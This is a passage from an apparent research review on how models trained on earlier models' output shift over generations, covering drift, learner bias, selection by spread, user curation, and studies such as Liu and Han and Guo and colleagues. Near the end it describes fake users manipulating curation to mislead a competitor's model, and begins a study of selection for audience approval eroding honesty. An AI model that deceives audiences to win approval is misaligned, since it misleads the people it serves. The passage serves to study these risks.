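Riis's variance formula shows why accumulating data limits drift so well. Suppose each model adds 200 texts to a corpus that started with 200. The new batch makes up a half of the corpus, then a third, then a quarter. The variance it adds is proportional to the square of that share, so it shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The sum of that series is finite, so a disposition that started at 10% would typically end up about 1.7 points from where it began, however many generations passed. If each batch replaced the corpus instead,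 the disposition would end at 0% or 100%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data are replaced but stays below a fixed limit if they accumulate.

Developers can't always train on all the data that accumulates. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore trained each generation on a fixed-size subset of the growing pool and saw gradual degradation. Schaeffer and colleagues regard replacing all the old data each generation as highly unrealistic, since earlier data stays on the internet after a model is trained. They expect average performance to hold up but some rare content to disappear.

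In some experiments, models degraded even with plenty of real data. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned an image generator on its own pictures. A standard measure of image error doubled within six rounds even when 90% of the images were real, and quality also fell when they kept all earlier images in the training set. The most influential factor was a setting that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely but vary less.

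Language models have a comparable setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model samples tokens at the probabilities it has learned, and lower temperatures favour more likely tokens. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) tested accumulation with a small language model and found that its error grew about 90 times faster per generation at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no such harm from accumulation at 0.3, with different models and data, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. But in both the image and text experiments, the harmful setting favours the same kind of output every time, so it acts as a directed force that a larger sample won't average away.

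### How much real data is enough?

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats real data as the counterpart of immigration. Each generation learns from $n$ samples of its predecessor's output plus $m$ fresh samples of real data. Variety then settles at a stable level instead of falling to zero. If $m$ is much smaller than $n$, that level is approximately

$$H_{\text{eq}} \approx H^{*}\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

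where $H^{*}$ is the variety of the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the variety, and ten keep about 95%.

The formula does not contain $n$ because $n$ cancels out. If we trace the ancestry of two texts back through the generations, each generation has a chance of about $1/n$ that they descend from the same parent text, in which case they match. There is also a chance of about $2m/n$ that one of them comes from the fresh real data, in which case they differ as often as two real texts would. Both chances are proportional to $1/n$, so the probability of reaching real data before a shared parent is $2m/(2m+1)$. In this model, ten real samples protect variety as well in a training set of two million as in one of 200.

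However, a lineage can keep 95% of its variety and still lose most of its rare traits, because the measure of variety depends mainly on common traits. A trait found in a fraction $p$ of real texts appears in a batch of $m$ with probability about $1 - e^{-mp}$. When $m = 1/p$, this is only 63%. A trait found in one text in 10,000 therefore needs about 10,000 real texts in every generation to have that chance of appearing. Gilestro calls even this a lower bound, because a trait that appears only once can be lost in the next round of sampling.

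The real texts also have to cover the right topic. Gilestro divided 1,000 simulated items into ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same amount of real data. Using it all on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it over all ten topics preserved 7%.

Gilestro's trained networks followed the theory only roughly. One was a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, which learned to draw handwritten digits in thirty varieties (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). Trained only on its own drawings, it went from thirty varieties to one within fifteen generations. When about 10% of its training data was real, it kept all thirty. This network collapsed faster than drift predicts because it exaggerated whatever was already common. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and they collapsed more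 slowly than drift predicts. Gilestro therefore describes a real network as Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias, which this report calls learner bias and which may speed up or slow down the loss of variety.

### Can drift move a model away from its target?

Drift is a poor explanation for any measurable gap in a common trait when the corpus is large. With a million independent texts per generation, a lineage that started at 10% flattery would typically need more than 50,000 generations to drift seven percentage points.

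Drift more plausibly matters in post-training, because the datasets are much smaller. If a developer uses an earlier model to write 200 example answers on a narrow subject, such as how to respond to someone who confesses to cheating in an exam, chance can shift a disposition by a couple of percentage points each time. If the developer repeated this with every new model and never went back to the original examples, the process would come close to the full replacement in the Wright–Fisher model.

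Drift can do harm even without a preferred direction, because a model that starts exactly on target can only move away from it. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size sets the length of each step and any bias in the learning procedure sets a direction. Their simplest example is an average, which could stand for how warm a model's answers are on some scale. If every generation learns from 200 samples, the average will typically be half a standard deviation from its true value after 50 generations. When each generation learns only from its predecessor's output, the number of samples per generation must grow faster than linearly to keep the total error bounded. Xu and colleagues also find that it must grow faster still if the bias is substantial.

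Random sampling is more likely to eliminate rare traits than common ones. Suppose a developer wants a model to have a hundred unusual scruples, such as asking, before helping someone publish a family letter, whether the other people named in it would mind. If each scruple appears in a single text and each generation replaces the corpus, only about 16 will survive ten generations. Those 16 will appear in about six texts each, so the expected number of scrupulous texts is still a hundred. But the model now lacks 84 of the scruples its developer wanted, and the greater frequency of the others does not make up for them. Drift does not change the expected frequency of any one trait, but it steadily reduces the number of different traits, which moves the model away from a target that includes many rare ones.

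In practice, the loss would be less severe because old human text stays in the corpus, including any examples of the scruple. A model might also infer the scruple from a more general concern for privacy, much as OPT-125m kept producing rare words that its training text had lost. How much either would help is unknown, because these experiments counted words, facts and kinds of image, and none tracked a moral disposition across generations. The loss would also be difficult to detect, since an average score for considerate behaviour could stay the same while most scruples disappeared. A developer would have to test for each one separately.

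## Why do models trained on model text shift in the same direction when nothing selects them?

Drift has no preferred direction, so drift alone would make separate lineages of models shift in different directions. In several experiments, however, they shifted in the same direction, although no reader or filter had selected among their outputs. The most likely explanation is learner bias, the consistent change that models add when they learn and write. Even a bias too small to notice in one model can determine where a lineage ends up, because each new model adds it again.

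### Iterated learning

The theory comes from research on human language. In iterated learning, each learner sees examples that the previous learner produced, infers the pattern behind them and produces new examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, calculated where such a chain leads if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

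$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the pattern and $d$ is the set of examples. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing any examples, and the posterior, $P(h \mid d)$, is the probability it gives afterwards. $P(d \mid h)$ is the chance of getting those examples if the hypothesis is right, and $P(d)$ is the average of that chance over all hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as the sum of everything that makes one pattern easier to learn than another, including limited memory and knowledge from other subjects, so it doesn't have to be inborn or even a belief.

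Their worked example uses two languages, but it works equally well with two styles of advice, flattering and plain. Each learner reads one page by the previous learner and then chooses a style to write in. Half of all pages give no clue to the style, because something like a list of opening hours reads the same in both. On the other half, writers slip into the style they didn't choose 5% of the time. Every learner starts with a prior probability of 60% for the flattering style. A page with no clue leaves that probability at 60%, a flattering page raises it to 97%, and a plain page lowers it to 7%. The learner then picks a style at random, using the resulting probability.

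A learner whose predecessor wrote plainly will therefore flatter 36% of the time, and one whose predecessor flattered will write plainly 24% of the time. Across many chains, the share of flatterers settles at the prior, 60%, because the two kinds of switch balance at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24). Griffiths and Kalish prove that the same thing happens with any set of hypotheses and any amount of data. The first writer's style soon stops mattering because the first page enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. If the first writer is plain, the fifth learner after them has a 59% chance of flattering.

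The proof assumes that all learners share one prior and know how writers produce their pages, that each learner chooses a hypothesis by sampling from the posterior, and that the chain can get from any style to any other. If flattering and plain pages never looked alike and no writer ever made a mistake, each chain would keep its first style permanently. Language models meet these conditions only loosely. They differ from one another and learn from many writers. Smith (2009) found in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* that when each learner learns from several individuals, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone.

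The sampling condition may matter most for AI. Suppose each learner instead adopts whichever style is more probable. A learner that sees a list of opening hours then becomes a flatterer every time, and the share of flatterers settles at 95% instead of 60%. It would also settle at 95% if the prior were 51% or 90%, because the result now depends only on how often pages give no clue and how often writers slip. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can be interpreted as this kind of learning. If that is right, a bias of 51 to 49 could shift a lineage as far as a strong bias would, even though a developer would struggle to detect it in any one model.

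### Drift with a pull

Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, connected this theory with the mathematics of drift by showing that when Bayesian learners estimate how common a variant is and pass it on, the process is equivalent to a Wright–Fisher model with mutation. The learners' prior pulls the population towards a balance point, as mutation does in genetics by repeatedly turning some copies of one variant into the other.

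A simple way to see this is to treat the prior as a set of imaginary texts. A learner that reads $N$ real texts behaves as if it had also read $n$ imaginary ones, of which a share $p$ flatter. The expected share of flattery in the next generation is then

$$\mathrm{E}[x_{t+1}] = x_t + \frac{n}{N+n}\,(p - x_t)$$

With 200 real texts and 16 imaginary ones, 8 of them flattering, the average share of flattering texts rises from 10% to about 13% in one generation and about 31% after ten. Individual lineages still vary around those averages by chance.

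A large corpus dilutes this kind of bias. If the learner were trained on a million real texts, the same 16 imaginary ones would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point per generation. The chain would still approach the balance point, but it would take about 43,000 generations to get halfway. Learner bias can matter at the scale of real training only if it comes from something that more text doesn't dilute.

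### Bias from the way models write

A sampling temperature below 1 is one such source, because it favours tokens that are already likely. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds of one token against another to the power $1/T$. Suppose that flattery depended on a single choice between two words. At a temperature of 0.8, a model that had learned to flatter 10% of the time would do so 6% of the time. The next model would learn the 6% rate and flatter 3% of the time, and after five generations the rate would be about 0.1%. A rate that started at 60% would rise to 78% over the same five generations. These figures don't depend on the size of the corpus. Real flattery involves many tokens, so the actual effect could be weaker or stronger.

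Text can converge in this way even without retraining. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave four models opening sentences from books, film scripts and news articles, and had each model rephrase the sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. When the models always chose the most probable token, they usually fell into a short loop within a few rounds. Given a sentence about a prologue, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", and Llama-3.1-8B between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins". Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences. Different models settled into different loops, which suggests that they don't share a single prior.

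### Eight models that moved together

Liu and Han's experiment is a strong demonstration of models shifting in the same direction. It used eight models from six organisations, each with between one and three billion parameters. In each generation, every model continued short prompts cut from human text, and all eight then trained on the same pool of 2,100 continuations. Each model restarted from its original weights every time, so only text passed between generations.

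The 20 most common English function words, such as "the", "of" and "and", fell from 211 per thousand words to 78 over five generations. The remaining words became longer, and many texts ended in chains of loosely related words. A run that continued to the tenth generation lost only four more function words per thousand, so the change had almost stopped.

Liu and Han used a separate language model to turn each model's writing into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They compared the directions of two movements by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Each model moved in almost the same direction as the other seven, with a mean cosine of 0.97. The shared pool alone could have caused this agreement. But when they repeated the experiment with new random choices at every step, each model moved in nearly the same direction as in the first run, with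 a mean cosine of 0.993. Two random walks in such a space would usually have a cosine close to zero.

The fall is also too large for drift to explain. Even if each of the 2,100 texts counted as only one independent sample, chance would typically change the function-word rate by about 9 per thousand in one generation and 20 in five. The actual fall was 133, and the rate fell by almost as much in the second run, from 212 to 82.

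The shift was caused by two common settings that Liu and Han had used when generating text. Both penalise a token for having already appeared, and function words are the tokens that writers repeat most. When Liu and Han removed both penalties, the models started at 302 function words per thousand, and the rate rose in each of the next four generations. The models also began to repeat themselves, and by the fourth generation a filter against repetitive text was rejecting about half of their output. The experiment shows that a consistent bias can move different models in the same direction, but not that their weights contain a shared preference for dropping "the".

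Someone chose those penalties, though presumably not to make function words rarer. They still count as learner bias rather than selection or curation because they change each text as the model writes it, before anyone can choose between texts. A developer who tests only a model's weights could miss this kind of bias.

### A dominant supplier and human text

Liu and Han also tested whether one model could pull the others towards its style by writing most of the pool. They chose Phi-2, a Microsoft model, because its original writing was the furthest from the other models'. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models ended further from its style than when all the models wrote equal shares. They mostly shifted in the usual direction, but more slowly.

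| Pool | Function words per 1,000 after five generations | Generations behind the equal-share pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (two runs) | 78 and 82 | – |
| 50% Phi-2 (two runs) | 79 and 82 | 0.75 and 1.3 |
| 90% Phi-2 (two runs) | 85 and 85 | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| 25% human text, 37.5% Phi-2 (one run) | 100 | 1.5 |
| 50% human text, 25% Phi-2 (one run) | 119 | 2.4 |

The last column comes from the models' positions in the abstract space. Other measures give a smaller delay for the 90% pool. It is about two generations when measured by how predictable the text was, and about one when measured by function words, though two ordinary runs already differ by 0.65 on that measure. The delay probably occurred because Phi-2 changed little when it trained mostly on its own text, so it kept filling the pool with text from an early stage. The delay also depends on which model supplies the text. When a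 different model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote half of the pool, the group didn't slow down.

Fresh human text also slowed the change without altering its direction. Even when half the pool was human, function words fell from 211 to 119 per thousand. A developer who mixed in human text in these proportions would therefore reduce the bias but not eliminate it. However, Liu and Han trained each model only lightly and restarted it every time. They suggest that a dominant supplier might pull the others towards itself if its influence could build up in their weights.

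### Structure that rises and then falls

In a longer experiment, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested predictions from iterated learning. Their paper, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describes retraining LLaMA-2-7B on its own text for ten generations, using 50,000 passages per generation, and repeating the experiment with Mistral-7B. As in Liu and Han's study, every generation started from the same base model. They usually sampled text at a temperature of 0.8.

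Their main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical forms. For example, two sentences about giving match in both meaning and form if each names the giver, then the gift, then the recipient. The score is higher when such matches are more common. In LLaMA-2's text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

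Guo and colleagues explain this with a result from experiments on people. Learners favour regular patterns because they are easier to pick up, which at first makes a language more systematic. But if nobody has to use the language to communicate, the distinctions that make it useful eventually disappear too. If the only change were a loss of rare content, we would expect a decline without this initial gain.

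The early rise could also have come from models cleaning up messy human text. Guo and colleagues therefore started the loop from an artificial corpus with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33, so the fall is better established than the rise. The ordinary chain ended at a similar score, 0.31, which Guo and colleagues read as a sign that both chains were converging on the model's prior. That is possible, but the ordinary chain was still falling, having dropped from 0.38 to 0.31 in its last three generations.

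They also compared two filters that each discarded 30% of the text. Random filtering made almost no difference, and the score ended at 0.33. The other filter kept the passages that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated highest for how well they answered questions, stayed consistent and held up when summarized, and the score ended at 0.48. Because both filters removed the same amount of text, the difference suggests that deliberate filtering can counteract learner bias, at least for a property that the filter's tests reward.

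Verb forms show the direction most clearly. Over the ten generations, the regular share of past forms in a test set rose from 62% to 87% in English and from 48% to 70% in German, and a comparable measure of regularity rose from 71% to 91% in Turkish. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the end. Drift also endangers rare forms, but most irregular verbs usually take their irregular form, so drift alone would normally preserve it. In Ahern and colleagues' American records, several verbs moved the opposite way, with "snuck" and "dove" gaining on "sneaked" and "dived". This suggests that the models' bias isn't just a copy of a trend among human speakers.

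Compositionality peaked sooner at a lower temperature, in the second generation at 0.5 and in the fourth at 1. Since it rose and fell even at 1, low temperature can't be the whole cause. Guo and colleagues describe the link with iterated learning as a structural correspondence and don't claim that training follows Bayes' rule exactly.

### How human data change the result

The damage done by the same loop can vary with the human text that goes into it. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) divided Reddit posts, Twitter posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two 20-generation chains on each cluster. In every generation, they trained one of four small base models, chosen at random, on a growing pool of human and generated text.

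Clusters with a more varied vocabulary generally lost more quality and diversity, while those with better writing lost less. Clusters with a wider range of meanings also tended to lose less quality. These effects mostly stayed within one type of text. When the team trained models on all three sites together, only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one site to another. Learner bias may therefore push the same model in different directions on different subjects, and an average over its whole output could hide this.

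Most of this evidence concerns style and sentence structure, and a preference for a word form such as "wringed" is different from a value. The retrained models were also small, with no more than about seven billion parameters. In all three retraining experiments, each generation started from a model that had already learned from a great deal of human text, which shaped its prior. Human text would shape the prior less in a model pretrained from scratch on a web full of model output.

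Kovač and colleagues tested political lean, which is closer to values. They mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators in five proportions and ran chains from each mixture. A larger model judged the lean of the results. Chains that began far to the left or right became more moderate. Those that began moderately left moved further left, and those that began moderately right crossed to the left. Neutral tweets became more common, and extreme ones on both sides became rarer.

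Convergence on a shared prior somewhat left of centre would produce roughly this pattern, although Kovač and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Such convergence also means that the same learner bias can weaken, strengthen or reverse a tendency, depending on where the human data start. But if the judge scored neutral tweets as slightly left-wing, a move towards neutrality could produce much the same pattern. The models were also imitating senators, so the political lean of their tweets doesn't show how they would answer a user who asked whom to vote for.

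## How does the unequal spread of outputs online act as selection?

Selection by spread occurs when people copy some texts more than others. It can make a trait more common even when the corpus is too large for drift to matter and the models add no bias of their own. Kulveit's essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives three conditions for evolution of any kind: variation, differences in fitness, and transmission. For recursive training, it helps to split transmission into two steps: text enters a corpus, and then a model learns from it.

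### The four links

For readers' tastes to make models more flattering, all of the following must hold:

- The outputs differ, so that some flatter the reader and others don't.
- The flattering ones spread more because they flatter.
- Their extra spread gives flattery a larger share of the next corpus.
- The next model picks up the habit from that corpus.

Any of these links can break. If every article on choosing a dog opens with a compliment, readers have no plain version to prefer.

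Pages also spread for reasons unrelated to the trait. A large newspaper's articles spread further than a dog walker's, but this changes the share of flattering pages only if the newspaper's articles are more or less flattering than the dog walker's. Many pages hardly spread at all. Most of the recent growth in AI text has come from sites that few others link to, and a crawler may save a page that nobody has read. Unread pages enter the corpus at whatever rate of flattery the model produced, so they dilute the audience's influence.

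Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a corpus, can cancel the effect of popularity. In the earlier example, readers turned 20 flattering texts into 30 copies. If the ten extra copies were word-for-word reposts, removing duplicates would bring the flattering share back to 20%. But if other site owners had asked a chatbot to reword the popular articles, a filter for exact copies would leave the extra texts in place.

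Deduplication also can't undo a choice made before publication. If the dog walker generates four versions of an article and posts the most flattering one, the posted article is unique, but the other three never reach the web. Some image generators offer users a similar choice. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures, includes only the enlarged ones. This is direct evidence that users' choices can decide what enters a training set, but only for images. The mathematical models of this kind of selection assume that popular outputs fill more of the next corpus, and don't measure whether popular text does so on the real web.

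The last link, learning, is fairly dependable in theory. Riis proves that a model trained to predict the next token learns the probabilities in the published text, or the closest match its architecture allows. The model therefore inherits the results of readers' choices without anyone choosing again. Sampling at a low temperature can still break the link by making a minority habit rarer. A text can also contain a trait without teaching it. For example, a model could learn that flattery is a fault from an article that quotes a chatbot's flattery to mock it.

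### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to an eleven-year-old joke post on Reddit. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then made a pizza with that amount of glue, ate it and wrote about it. By June, according to Fortune (2024), people who asked Google how much glue to add to pizza could get the same answer, now citing her article.

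The news reports suggest that this loop ran through search retrieval, not through training data as Kulveit presents it. In search retrieval, a system looks up web pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. The AI Overview cited the article directly within weeks of its publication, which would be very fast for retraining. Even in 2026, about three months separated the newest web pages in Anthropic's training data from the finished model. Android Authority also got "an eighth of a cup" from a featured snippet, a highlighted passage that Google selects from a web page without generative AI, so the answer could reappear without any language model being trained on it.

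In this case, therefore, outputs varied, one of them spread because it was absurd, and the collection of pages changed as a result. The case doesn't show a model learning the advice. This matters because a retrieved answer is easy to switch off. According to 9to5Google, Google responded to the first mistakes in part by turning off AI Overviews for the searches that had triggered them. If a model had learned the advice in training, it could have repeated it without citing any page, and the source would have been harder to find. The case also shows that disapproval doesn't prevent copying. Journalists repeated the advice because it was ridiculous, and each article gave the search engine another page to draw on.

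### How fast a preferred trait spreads

Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when users choose among a model's outputs and the next model trains only on their choices. They call this "curation", but it is selection by spread in the sense used here. A user sees $K$ outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward, a measure of how much users like output $x$. If $p_t(x)$ is the output's share in generation $t$ and $K$ is large, then

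$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathrm{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator is the average of $e^r$ over all current outputs, and it keeps the shares adding up to 100%. Evolutionary theorists call this kind of rule a replicator equation, with $e^r$ as the fitness.

Suppose that 1% of texts flatter and that users' choices give those texts a 10% copying advantage. The odds of a text being flattering start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Flattery reaches half the corpus when the odds have grown 99-fold:

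$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.1} \approx 48$$

With a twofold advantage, the same calculation gives about 7 generations. If a generation took a year, flattery would make up half the corpus by the early 2030s with the twofold advantage and by the 2070s with the 10% one. The early growth is easy to miss because, after ten generations with a 10% advantage, flattery has risen only from 1% to 2.6%.

The speed of selection depends on how much the texts differ in popularity. In each generation, the mean of $e^r$ rises by its variance divided by its mean. This is the covariance term of the Price equation, with fitness itself as the trait. The mean rises slowly while nearly every text is plain, rises faster when both kinds are common, and stops rising when every text is equally popular. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mean approaches the highest value available at the start and that the variance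 falls to zero.

Variety among equally popular texts can survive. With repeated retraining, the model's output approaches the most popular part of its original output, in the original proportions. This process can't produce a more appealing kind of flattery, because it only changes the shares of texts that the first model could already write. New kinds have to come from the models' errors and biases, or from people.

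A new trait also has to survive drift. If each generation replaces the whole corpus, a trait that starts in a single text has about an 82% chance of disappearing even if it is copied 10% more often than the alternatives. If it is copied twice as often, the chance is about 20%. Selection becomes reliable only once a trait is in enough texts for chance losses to average out.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Similarly, readers who only want clear writing could change which subjects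 or opinions are common, if some are easier to write about clearly.

The same mathematics links users' choices to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of post-training. In RLHF, a developer trains a model towards a reward learned from people's ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ generations of user choice have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so the penalty after ten generations is a tenth of what it was after one. A developer using RLHF chooses the strength of the penalty, but under user choice it weakens automatically with each generation.

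### How human text limits the effect

The figures of 48 and 7 generations apply when model output replaces the whole corpus and users compare many candidates. With only four candidates, a rare trait that users like twice as much as the alternative becomes 1.6 times as common each generation, instead of twice as common.

Human text makes a larger difference. Suppose part of every corpus is human text in which 1% of pages always flatter, and readers' preferences act only on the rest. The flattering share then settles at the following levels:

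| Human text in each corpus | 10% copying advantage | Twofold copying advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 7.3% |

A rare trait grows strongly only if its copying advantage more than makes up for the share of the corpus that selection doesn't reach. If model text is 90% of the corpus, an advantage of 1.1 gives 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, just under the threshold of 1, while a twofold advantage gives 1.8. A modest preference that would eventually spread a trait throughout a purely synthetic corpus may therefore have almost no effect on a mixed one.

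Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that if users' picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates they choose from, the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data, although its average reward remains above the starting level. With four candidates, the threshold is a quarter. In an image experiment with one third user-chosen output and two thirds real images, the classes stayed roughly equal in size while the reward rose and then levelled off.

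### Typical text and text that meets a standard

The readers in this model have a consistent preference, and Riis's second theorem compares publication with and without such a standard. In descriptive publication, writers publish text that follows the patterns already in the corpus. They may think for a long time first, but they don't check the result against anything outside those patterns. In normative publication, they first score or check the text, for example for correctness or novelty.

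The theorem is about patterns longer than a writer's memory. Suppose a corpus repeats the sequence 0011 forever. The last two symbols determine the next one exactly. But each symbol is followed by 0 and 1 equally often, so a model that uses only the last symbol produces what looks like a series of coin tosses. Riis proves that a corpus can be stable under descriptive publication only if such short-memory models can reproduce all its patterns. Normative publication can keep longer patterns if the standard requires them.

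Riis ran both descriptive and normative publication for 40 generations from the same starting corpus of five symbols, and measured how many extra bits were needed to encode a block of five symbols using the predictions of a model that remembers only two. Under descriptive publication, this number fell almost to zero. Under normative publication, it settled at 2.57 bits, about 55% of the theoretical maximum of 4.64. A heading on the published plot gives 0.109, but the caption and the appendix both give 2.57, so the heading is probably a mistake.

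This experiment's design favors normative publication. In that run, 80% of every new corpus came from a fixed target that Riis had chosen independently of the starting text. That is closer to adding outside text each generation than to readers choosing among a model's outputs, and it made the longer patterns very unlikely to disappear.

A standard also needn't be good. Riis has quality, correctness and novelty in mind, but a public that consistently rewards compliments is applying a standard too. A test can establish whether code or a proof works. In open-ended prose, Riis notes, a filter may instead reinforce existing social or editorial preferences, and text that wins approval needn't be honest.

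Even a strict standard can remove useful material. People usually publish the finished proof or working program and leave out the failed attempts. According to Riis, this helps later models imitate finished work but can deprive them of examples of searching for an answer and correcting mistakes.

### When preferences follow the models

People who read model-written text every day may come to like its style. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents this by moving users' preferences towards the model's average output after each round. If the training data consists entirely of users' picks, the loop has a possible end state for every kind of output, in which the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. An early lead can therefore also decide which output wins, whereas with fixed preferences users'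 taste determines it.

The team tested this on CIFAR-10. When users started out preferring aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the generated pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users started out preferring cats, cats came to dominate. However, preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so the original preferences still had about 82% of their weight at the end. A fixed preference for aeroplanes would have produced much the same result, as one did in Ferbach and colleagues' work. The experiment demonstrates lock-in, but it is weak evidence that changing preferences cause it.

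Real data again limited the effect. When 90% of each training batch consisted of real pictures, spread evenly across the classes, the output stayed almost evenly divided whether users had started with aeroplanes or cats. When only half the data was real and users started with aeroplanes, four of the other classes fell from about 10% each to between 5.9% and 7.7%. The mix of real pictures also mattered. When a third of the data was real but those pictures were weighted towards the same four classes, each of the four stayed above 8%.

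Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough real data, training reaches the same end state from any starting point. But with preferences as strong as those in the experiment, their proof applies only if users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. They describe this limit as conservative, and the experiments suggest that it is. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem that real data helps in practice.

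If readers of flattering text come to expect flattery, the copying advantage of such text will grow as it spreads. Readers may also start to write flattering text themselves. New human text would then contain more flattery, so it would restrain the loop less than the table suggests.

### When several models share the loop

A model trained on web data learns from the output of rival models as well as its own, and the models' users may want different things. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two image generators that trained partly on each other's pictures. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. At first, half of each model's training data was real and half was user-chosen. The team then added more user-chosen pictures to the warm model's data, raising their share to 60%.

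Adding more user-chosen pictures made the warm model's pictures warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. When that share was larger, adding them made the warm model score worse on its own users' preference, because many of the added pictures reflected the other audience's taste. When the two models depended very heavily on each other, neither satisfied its users, and adding more user-chosen pictures made little difference.

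Feedback between models is another possible cause, besides conflicting picks. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which the added data pushes in the right direction, but feedback through the second model reverses its effect. The example uses made-up numbers for how strongly an image model and a text model influence each other, but it shows that a developer can't predict the result just by checking whether users chose well.

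The results suggest that shared tastes matter most for model values. If the users of every chatbot like compliments, text from rival models will add to the pressure towards flattery. If some audiences want warmth and others want bluntness, their choices may partly cancel out, and each model may move towards the preferences of other models' users.

A small text experiment points to another limit. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short passages, but they swapped the inputs, so the first copy saw only short passages and the second only long articles. Each copy's score on its own task hardly changed, while its score on the kind of text it had trained on improved. Selection among articles about dogs might likewise have little effect on a model's answers about tax.

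### When someone manipulates the choices

Some of an output's audience may be fake. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to make misleading choices on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's next model learns the wrong preferences. Paid shares and fake accounts on the open web could mislead models in the same way.

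If the outputs that the fake users favour tend to be ones real users also like, the model still moves towards what real users want. If the two sets of preferences are negatively correlated, this is no longer guaranteed, and the average reward may fall.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked the image classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first. Wei and Zhang reversed 20% of the recorded comparisons between pairs of pictures. When they chose the comparisons whose reversal would do the most damage, the model ended up producing mainly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes that users liked least. Reversing the same number at random did less harm, and the results varied widely between runs. The amount of noise in users' choices is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because a small organised group can affect the model more than a larger number of careless users.

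The targeted manipulation didn't noticeably reduce image quality, so an ordinary quality check would probably have missed it. Adding real pictures moved the output back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but not towards the classes that users preferred. Wei and Zhang count this as a failure because their aim is to satisfy users. A developer who wants output closer to ordinary human writing than to what people click on would consider the same result a partial success.

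## What happens to a model's honesty when its outputs are selected for audience approval?

In the experiments with image generators, the audience only had to like a picture. Text can also make false claims, and readers often can't tell from the text alone. If a false claim makes a post more appealing and nobody checks it, selection for approval will favour the false version.

### Training on the messages an audience prefers

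El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how selection for audience approval affects honesty in two open language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to these sources.

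For each source text, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated audience members read both, commented on them and each picked one. GPT-4o mini played all twenty from short character sketches, such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

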